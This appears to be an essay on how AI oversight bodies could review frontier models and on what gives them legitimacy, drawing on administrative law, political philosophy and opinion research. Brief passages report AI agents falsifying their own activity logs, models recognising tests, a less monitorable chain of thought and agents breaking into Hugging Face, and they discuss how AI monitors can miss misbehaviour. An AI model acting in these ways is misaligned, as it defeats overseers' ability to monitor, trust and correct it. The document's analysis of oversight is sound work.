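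Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that neither number measures safety, because a review can be "long and inadequate, or short and excellent". They also see no reason in principle why checking a model should take less time than training it, so a developer does not lose control when the two numbers become equal. Developers could manipulate both numbers, for example by starting the first clock late or by calling a shallow review complete. They therefore want an independent supervisor to run both clocks, record each stage of development, and publish any override of the rule.

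A developer could publish its rule, and how long it takes to build and to check, without anyone's agreement, but making the rule binding would require a contract or a law. The times would be most useful as a trend. If a developer's time to build falls from twelve months to four while its time to check stays at six, its board should ask what the reviewers are leaving out.

Both clocks could show no problem while staff missed an important warning. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw signs in May 2026 that they did not understand until July. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat this two-month lag as typical, but they think developers should record such intervals. A 30-day outside review that began at the first signs would have ended before anyone at OpenAI understood them. The records would probably understate the problem, because a developer can measure the lag only for signs it eventually recognises.

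### When the overseer can't judge the system

OpenAI's staff took two months even with full access, so it is unclear how outsiders would manage with a much more capable system. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Citizens need a comparable mind to follow the reasons for a decision, to contest it, or to tell whether an official has done a good job. Even someone who trusts an expert without following their reasoning has to be able to judge the expert's record.

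Rost considers an extreme case, a superintelligent AI with limited powers to govern, and finds serious failures on four of his six tests of good government. Better institutions might fix two of them, by keeping the AI within its mandate and by coping if it failed. He thinks the other two need new political theory, because citizens could neither follow the AI's reasons nor effectively contest its decisions. Normally, if one check fails, another may catch the problem, as when a legislature acts because a court hasn't. But if every check relies on people's ability to assess the AI, they all weaken together.

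An oversight body for AI companies faces the difficulty that the people building a system may not understand it either. Comparing existing arrangements, Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS predicts little better than untrained volunteers, and outsiders can't check its method mainly because the company keeps it secret. A court could solve much of that problem by ordering disclosure. Disclosure would help less with a frontier model that can recognise tests, because even its weights and complete training logs would not show how it will behave outside tests.

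Rost admits that his six cases can't show whether unequal ability is what weakens oversight, because the most capable systems also have some of the weakest arrangements, such as voluntary promises. Those promises are voluntary because the companies designed them that way, and a legislature could make them binding now.

### Reasons and records

Courts and legislatures have long overseen agencies that know more than they do. As Caputo points out, Congress gives an agency a limited task and a principle to follow. Courts then check the agency's reasons. In 1983, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that the government had wrongly scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials thought carmakers would mostly fit belts that people could detach, but they had not explained why they did not require airbags instead. The judges could see that this explanation was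 missing without having the agency's technical expertise.

An oversight body could question a developer in the same way. Without following the mathematics of the model's design, it could ask OpenAI why it did not release a slower version of GPT-6 Astra that was easier to monitor. This is a good reply to Rost where the developer's decisions are concerned, because overseers don't need to be as clever as the people they question.

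The reply is weaker when applied to the model itself. An agency's critics include companies, academics and former officials who know the subject as well as the agency does and can tell a judge what the record leaves out, but few people outside a developer know its newest model that well. The record may also be false. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a separate system to write agents' activity logs, noting that some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own in 2026. Caputo suggested in 2025 that reading a model's chain of thought and studying its inner workings might eventually give overseers more assurance than they have about human officials. Since then, OpenAI has released a model whose chain of thought is considerably harder to monitor.

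A body that can't judge a model's reasoning should rely more on what it can check from outside, such as whether an agent can reach the internet and whether staff can shut it down. Rost finds that the power to correct or stop a system depends more on how well the institution is designed, and is less consistently weakened by a gap in ability between overseers and the system. These checks would not catch every danger, especially bad advice that people choose to follow.

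Demanding reasons and records also takes time. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but the experts' work is hard for others to oversee. Courts respond by requiring more procedure, which slows the experts down. American officials recently took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard, during which they processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Several generations of frontier models could be released in that time. Without such procedure, however, overseers may defer to the experts. Justice John Paul Stevens said "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" during the court's deliberations in a technical pollution case.

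### Using AI to review AI

Caputo thinks AI could help overseers overcome this problem. It could translate technical material, identify the assumptions a conclusion depends on, and let a judge or legislator ask questions about a huge record with little effort. American agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of AI. In his earlier paper, he suggested that AI could also work out where testers should look for faults, or propose a capability threshold, with a person making the final decision.

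The time AI saves depends on how much of a review is reading. Suppose a 30-day review takes 12 days to read transcripts and documents, 10 to run tests, and 8 to question the developer and decide. If AI cuts the reading time by 90%, the review still takes just over 19 days, because the other work takes 18. The oversight body might do better to keep the 30 days and use the saved time for the final discussion, which the FDA seems to have rushed.

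An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the model it reviews, especially if one was trained on the other's answers or both were trained on much the same text. A second opinion then adds little, as with human reviewers who share errors. Suppose 200 transcripts show serious misbehaviour, and the developer's AI monitor and the overseer's each miss 10% of them. About two transcripts get past both monitors if their mistakes are independent, but 20 do if they miss the same ones. Using models from different companies should help, but nobody should assume the models' mistakes are independent without testing it.

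Spot checks by people may not reveal what an AI reviewer misses. If 20 of the 100,000 transcripts it has cleared are bad, a person who reads 1,000 at random has about an 18% chance of finding one or more of them. A better test is to plant transcripts with known problems. If the AI catches 40 of 50, it misses about a fifth of problems like those, though the test can't measure how often it misses kinds that nobody thought to plant.

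For government uses of AI, Caputo proposes a file that records each system's purpose, version, test results and monitoring, and a rule on when an update is large enough to require new procedures. An AI oversight body could adopt both for its own tools. If it replaced its AI reviewer halfway through a review, it would have to repeat the planted test and recheck the transcripts the old version had cleared, so its deadline would need to allow time for this.

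## What gives such a body the right to decide?

An AI reviewer could help an oversight body understand a model, but it couldn't give the body the right to decide what happens to that model. A developer might accept every finding of fact behind a 60-day delay and still ask why the body gets to impose it. If the body allowed the release instead, anyone later hurt by a cyberattack could ask why the body got to make that decision.

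### Having the right and seeming to have it

Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* distinguishes an institution's normative legitimacy, its right to rule, from its sociological legitimacy, people's belief that it has that right.

According to Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's right to rule gives people a reason to comply with its decisions even when they disagree. In the invented case, a developer that thought the 60-day delay was a mistake would still have a reason to wait if a legitimate body had ordered it. Buchanan and Keohane set a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and would have no institutions with which to pursue it if they supported only just ones.

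People can see a body as legitimate even when it has done nothing to earn that legitimacy. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed Facebook users decisions to remove or keep posts. Users considered a decision more legitimate when they read that a panel of experts had made it than when they read that a jury of users had, even though no panel existed and the researchers had picked the outcomes at random.

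OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but the staff didn't accept the decision and it lasted five days. An oversight body therefore needs both legal authority and acceptance by the people its decisions affect, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

### Where the right could come from

A legal mandate is the easiest source of this right to check, because a court can read the statute. But a law can give a body only as much right to decide as the lawmaker had. Buchanan and Keohane argue on these grounds that agreement between states isn't enough to make an international body legitimate, since many governments have no right to rule their own people. Officials can also claim more power than a mandate gives them, as the US Commerce Department may have done in June 2026 when it treated the use of a model as an export.

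Democratic authorisation gives a law more moral force, but that force weakens with each step of delegation. Americans elect a president, who signed an order under which the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models to review. Hardly any voters can have had an opinion about that test. Buchanan and Keohane think that in long chains like this, the influence of the popular will can become "merely nominal". Elections also leave out foreigners, who may suffer from an attack or benefit from a model as much as any voter.

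Expertise helps a body decide well, but the philosopher David Estlund argues that it does not by itself give anyone authority. He calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost explains. A doctor may know better than a patient which operation would work, but still needs the patient's permission. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, offered a narrower defence of expert authority, in which an authority is legitimate when following its orders helps people act on reasons they already have. People can judge whether it does only from the authority's record, which a new AI body wouldn't have.

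A developer's consent is a good reason to hold it to an agreement it signed. That consent does much less to justify the agreement to everyone else, since the people a cyberattack would harm signed nothing. Even for the developer, consent may justify little if it had no real choice. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about weak states that join the World Trade Organization because staying out would hurt them too much. A small AI company might join the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI for the same reason, if customers came to insist on the Authority's approval.

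The people affected by a decision could help make it. Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. Giving them seats on the oversight body is one way to do this. But almost anyone could be affected by a frontier model, so it is hard to decide who should get a seat. The people who would lose most from a delay, such as patients who would die before a discovery could save them, usually don't know that they are in this group. Seats tend to go to organised groups, which favours companies over patients because companies are better organised.

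### Input, output and throughput

In 1999, writing about the European Union, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf sorted sources of legitimacy into two groups. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and representation, and output legitimacy comes from solving problems effectively. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) connects them to Abraham Lincoln's description of democracy, with input as government by and of the people and output as government for the people. Scharpf thought both were necessary, but that the EU had to concentrate on output because Europeans lacked the common identity that input requires.

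No electorate covers everyone whom frontier models affect, so designers of an AI body may be tempted to base its legitimacy on what it achieves. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy on this basis even if they are not democratic, and that people can reliably identify the lawmaking and judicial arrangements that do.

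Good results are a weak basis for an AI oversight body's authority, because few people can see them. A central bank's critics get new inflation figures every month, but there are so few frontier AI releases that the public would have to take an oversight body's success largely on trust for years.

Vivien Schmidt added a third category, throughput, for what happens between the input and the output. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by how accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to outside groups a process is. These qualities can conflict. A body that invites every interested company to its hearings is open, but the companies may crowd out everyone else.

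Scholars often assume that input and output can partly replace each other. Voters who chose a policy may forgive poor results, and people who like the results may not mind that nobody asked them. According to Schmidt and Wood, throughput differs because a fair process cannot make up for bad results or a lack of participation, but an unfair one can discredit both. If a body with a clear legislative mandate hid a failed test, people would have reason to doubt all its approvals. But a company committee that followed perfect procedures would still be choosing how much risk other people should bear. Since an AI oversight body will struggle to prove that its results are good, it needs both a sound procedure and some real authorisation from the public.

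### Four conditions for a fair decision

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on a similar problem in American health care. Insurers had to refuse some treatments, and there was no principle everyone accepted for choosing which ones. In 1997 Daniels and Sabin proposed that patients could still regard a refusal as legitimate if the insurer met four conditions.

1. It makes its decisions and its reasons public.
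2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money.
3. People can challenge a decision, and the insurer can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. Someone enforces the other three conditions, either through regulation or through a voluntary scheme.

The table applies these conditions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the European Commission's AI Office.

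| Condition | Safety and Security Committee | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Confidential proceedings; two requests for delay became known through court testimony | Requests give the developer their legal basis; the public has learned little about them |
| Relevant reasons | OpenAI's mission, with no published account of how much risk a benefit justifies | Duties in the AI Act to reduce systemic risk, with no figure for how much risk is acceptable |
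| Appeal | No known route for users, staff or people at risk | Developers can challenge a fine in court; people at risk would find it much harder to bring a case |
| Enforcement | Two attorneys general can enforce the 2025 agreements, which are not known to require public reasons or appeals | EU courts, and an ombudsman who can investigate complaints but not impose a remedy |

The AI Office does better, mainly because courts can overrule it. Both bodies have the same gap in the second row. They state a purpose that fair-minded people could accept, but not how much capability they would trade for safety, which is what decides hard cases. Both also give the developer a better chance to object than the people who would bear the risk. A developer knows at once when its release is blocked, while the public may not know that anyone made a decision.

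NICE, the English medicines body, comes closer to meeting all four conditions. It publishes its reasoning, and both drug companies and patients' groups can appeal. But in 2008 the Court of Appeal found its process unfair because it had given the drug company Eisai a read-only copy of the spreadsheet model behind its guidance on an Alzheimer's drug. The court held that Eisai needed a working copy so that it could change the assumptions and see whether the result changed. An AI body that ordered a 60-day delay should give the developer its calculations as well as its conclusion. It should do the same for the safety staff when it refuses a delay.

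Some evidence, such as a classified cyber test, has to stay secret. Rost describes how Wisconsin's Supreme Court dealt with COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending by a method its owner would not reveal. The court let judges consult it, but required written warnings about its limitations and did not let it determine a sentence. An AI body could likewise consider a classified test without letting it settle a case alone. This rule might need an exception for emergencies, with a short time limit.

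Meeting the four conditions would not make a decision correct. Two bodies could meet them all and still reach opposite decisions about the same model, because one gave a serious misuse a weight of 40 and the other gave it 250. The conditions give the losing side a reason to accept a decision as fair, but they don't settle who should choose the weight.

### Should experts or voters set the exchange rate?

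Some people want experts to weigh safety against capability themselves, because politicians have weighed other risks badly. In 1993 Stephen Breyer, the future Supreme Court justice, argued that American regulators spent huge sums on tiny risks while neglecting larger ones, partly because Congress reacted to public alarm. He proposed a small group of civil servants, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across agencies. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 American measures for saving lives. They estimated that the same money, spent where it did the most good, could save about 60,000 more people a year.

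Legislatures could make worse mistakes of this kind with AI. They might ban something harmless after a frightening incident, or ignore a serious danger because a product is popular. Politicians facing an election, like developers facing a rival, also have a reason to care too much about short-term benefits.

The other side replies that the public often disagrees with experts about what matters, not about the facts. In surveys that the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues conducted in the 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. Yet the two lay groups' estimates of how many people it killed in an average year were among the lowest on the list. They rated it as very risky because they dreaded a catastrophe, while the experts' ratings followed the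 expected number of deaths. Nothing an expert knows makes it a mistake to dread one accident that kills 10,000 people more than 10,000 accidents that kill one person each.

Rost sets out further arguments against rule by experts. Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, doubted that anyone could find a group with enough knowledge and virtue to be trusted to rule. Hélène Landemore argues that a varied group of people who deliberate together can reach better answers than a few very able individuals. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. On Pettit's view, a company committee that always decided well would still leave the public dependent on its goodwill.

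The case for political control is strongest for the exchange rate itself. Tengs and Graham's result supports spending money consistently once somebody has decided what counts as a benefit, and Breyer's group could have helped with that, but the result does not show that experts should decide how much worse a catastrophe is than many small losses. Experts can still tell a legislature what its choice would mean. With a weight of 250, for example, a delay that removed all the risk would be worthwhile whenever the chance of misuse was above 0.4%. If that led to ten 60-day delays a year, the public would lose 10 units of benefit. Some legislators who liked the weight might reconsider when they saw that loss.

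In a June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI argued that the pace of AI should be decided through democratic processes and not by any one laboratory. Its plan would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

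Under this plan, Congress would decide what developers must test and disclose, but the developer would still decide how much capability to give up for safety in each case. CAISI might recommend the 60-day delay, and the developer could publish the recommendation, explain why it disagreed, and release the model. OpenAI also wanted the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. That would give developers one set of rules, but it would take the decision away from the state legislatures that had already acted. OpenAI's blueprint sensibly calls for building up CAISI's skills before giving it more duties, but it does not explain how voters would control the pace of AI if no public body could delay a release.

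### When a legislature sets the weights

An obvious compromise is for a legislature to choose the weights and an expert body to apply them. In the invented case, a law might count a serious misuse as 100 units of harm. Experts would then estimate its probability, but neither they nor the developer could change the 100.

A legislature can usually agree on a single number. Suppose three parties of equal size want weights of 40, 100 and 250, and each prefers a number closer to its own. A proposal of 100 beats 40 because the parties that want 100 and 250 vote for it, and it beats 250 because the parties that want 40 and 100 do. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle position wins in cases like this.

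The method can fail when the law has to set several weights at once. Suppose the law divides 100 points of priority among preventing cyberattacks, preventing biological misuse and gaining the benefits of faster release, and three parties each care about a different one and nothing else. If they start with an equal split, two of them can vote to take points from the third. The third can then offer one of the winners a better deal. A new majority can overturn any division, so the result may depend on who controls the agenda or when the parties get tired. Legislators who foresee this may prefer a vague law that lets every party claim to have won.

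Congress told the US Environmental Protection Agency to set air pollution limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and in 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that the agency may not consider costs when it does so. But for some pollutants nobody has found a completely safe level, and a limit of zero would close much of the economy. The agency must choose how much harm to tolerate, then defend the number on scientific grounds. In 1995 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this practice of presenting policy choices as science a "science charade". A law that required an AI body to prevent "unreasonable risk" would encourage the same behaviour.

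Even an exact weight may not determine the result, because the body still chooses the estimate it is multiplied by. With a weight of 100 and the average estimate of 1.25%, the expected harm in the invented case is 1.25 units and the model must wait. With the lowest estimate, 0.5%, the expected harm would be 0.5 units and the developer could release the model. Cutting the weight to 40 and keeping the average estimate would give the same figure, so a body that disliked the legislature's choice of weight could undo it without admitting it. The law should therefore also specify how to combine experts' estimates and how cautious to be.

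New kinds of harm are harder to legislate for. A law passed in 2025 might have given weights to cyberattacks and biological weapons, but probably not to a loss of monitorability, which became one of the main disputes about GPT-6 Astra a year later. The body would have to invent a weight or ignore the harm. It could use a provisional weight, publish it, and ask the legislature to confirm or change it by a fixed date. This would give the body some political power, but the power would be temporary and its use would be public.

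Politicians may also change a weight for unrelated reasons, as British ministers did with NICE's range. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring a separate vote on any change, with an independent estimate of its effects. It couldn't remove the risk without also removing democratic control.

### Decisions that affect other countries

No national legislature has a clear right to decide for everyone how much capability to give up for safety. If an American body delayed a model for 60 days, hospitals in Kenya and Ohio would lose its benefits, and banks in Germany might escape an attack. Neither Kenyans nor Germans would have had a vote. Buchanan and Keohane looked for a standard that suits such cases. They rejected the consent of all states because it would give tyrannies a veto, and global democracy because the world has no institutions or common public that could support it.

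Buchanan and Keohane's own standard has three parts. First, democracies that respect their citizens' rights must continue to consent to the institution. Second, the institution should avoid serious injustice, such as violating basic human rights, bring benefits that no feasible alternative could clearly improve on, and live up to its own procedures and goals. Third, it must give outsiders the information they need to judge all this and to argue for changing its aims. The criteria in the second part are not strict requirements. An institution that meets more of them has a stronger claim to legitimacy, and people may have to put up with a flawed one if the alternatives are worse.

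The standard is meant for multilateral institutions, but it helps to show what was wrong with the American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026. The order cut off users abroad, though no other democracy had agreed to give the Commerce Department that role. The department also kept its evidence secret. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect a used car. The buyer can't tell what is wrong with the car but has good reason to expect the worst. They allow exceptions to openness, but it would be hard to use one to justify withholding all the reasons for an order.

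An international body created by several democracies would do better on consent, but it could still be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has long answered more to its biggest donors than to the people its loans affect. An AI body run by the countries with frontier developers might similarly neglect poorer countries, which could suffer from an attack without much say in how to prevent it. Buchanan and Keohane propose letting outsiders challenge who holds an institution to account, what standards it must meet, and whether it has met them.

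China's consent would not add to the body's legitimacy under this standard, because China is not a democracy. But the body could still need China's cooperation to bring the benefits that would justify its existence, since a limit that Chinese developers ignored might achieve little. Its designers might therefore have to give the Chinese government influence that they could defend only on practical grounds.

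Buchanan and Keohane also rely on journalists, campaigners and researchers to watch an institution from outside. Each may know only a little, but officials can't predict when someone will combine that information, so they have a reason to behave well. AI already has some such watchers, including the two non-profits behind Not For Private Gain. They can reveal a lot, but they depend on lawsuits and leaks when the institution publishes little.

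### What people accept

Pan and colleagues' experiment provides some of the most direct evidence on which decision-makers people prefer. They recruited 93 American Facebook users through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant saw four decisions about controversial posts and read that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had made them. Participants then answered five questions about each decision, such as whether the decision-maker could be trusted and whether Facebook should keep using it. The highest and lowest possible total scores were 20 points apart.

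Expert panels scored 1.68 points higher than juries and 1.81 higher than algorithms. Their 1.02-point lead over contractors could have been due to chance. The researchers had expected juries to do best because juries are independent and democratic. But 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 25% praised the experts' training.

Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered much more than who made it. Scores differed by about 7.4 points between those who most disagreed and those who most agreed. Each step on the five-point agreement scale corresponded to a difference of 1.87 points, more than the gap between panels and juries. This effect was about the same for all four decision-makers, so the experiment provides no evidence that an expert panel makes an unwelcome decision easier to accept.

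The study was small, and its participants were whiter and better educated than American Facebook users in general. They read only short descriptions of the posts and had no stake in them. The true gap between panels and juries could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to nearly three points. The most important limit for AI is that the experiment concerned how people enforce rules, not how they write them. People may want experts to judge whether a model exceeds a limit but want someone else to set it.

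Procedure appears to matter more in research on courts and the police. In studies that Pan and colleagues review, people think better of authorities that explain their decisions and let people state their views, whatever the outcome. The US Supreme Court also seems to have built up goodwill. After it settled the 2000 presidential election, officials complied quickly and its standing did not measurably fall. A new AI oversight body would start without that goodwill.

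Field experiments have given mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly chose 30 of 60 roadside breath-testing operations and gave the officers a script that stressed respect, explanation and listening. Drivers who heard it rated the police as fairer, though only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire. A similar approach in Scotland slightly lowered drivers' satisfaction. In 2019 Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reported a large set of experiments on how people respond to public decisions. Procedure had some effect on acceptance, but liking the outcome had by far the strongest. That agrees with Pan and colleagues' result, and suggests that a fair process will win over only some of the people who lose.

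Polls show that most Americans distrust both of the main candidates for deciding these disputes, companies and the government. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of 5,410 adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among 1,013 AI experts, the figures were 55% and 53%. A Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults that spring found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems.

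Opinions differ between countries as well. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, the median was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. All these surveys predate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so the figures may since have changed. The surveys also don't establish the exchange rate. Gallup did not ask how much slower development people would accept in return for safety, so someone who accepts slower development might give a serious misuse a weight of 40 or of 250.

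Citizens' assemblies can consider such questions in more depth, because their members hear evidence and talk to each other before they answer. In 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University held an online forum on chatbots with 1,545 people from four countries. That same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The principles the participants chose overlapped by only about half with the ones Anthropic had written, which is a good reason not to assume that a developer knows what the public wants.

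None of these groups decided whether to release a frontier model, and the organisers were free to ignore the results. A small assembly is also an imprecise measure of public opinion. If the public is evenly divided on a question, chance could move the vote of 60 randomly chosen members by up to 13 percentage points either way. People who decline the invitation may differ from those who accept it, and whoever chooses the speakers can influence the result.

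People outside an assembly may also judge it by its conclusions. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues surveyed people in 15 western European countries and reported in 2023 that support for assemblies depended partly on whether people expected to like the outcome. An AI oversight body therefore has reason to consult the public about the exchange rate between safety and capability before any particular model is in dispute. Developers and critics won't yet know which of them a given weight will favour, so they will have less reason to reject the process because of its result.
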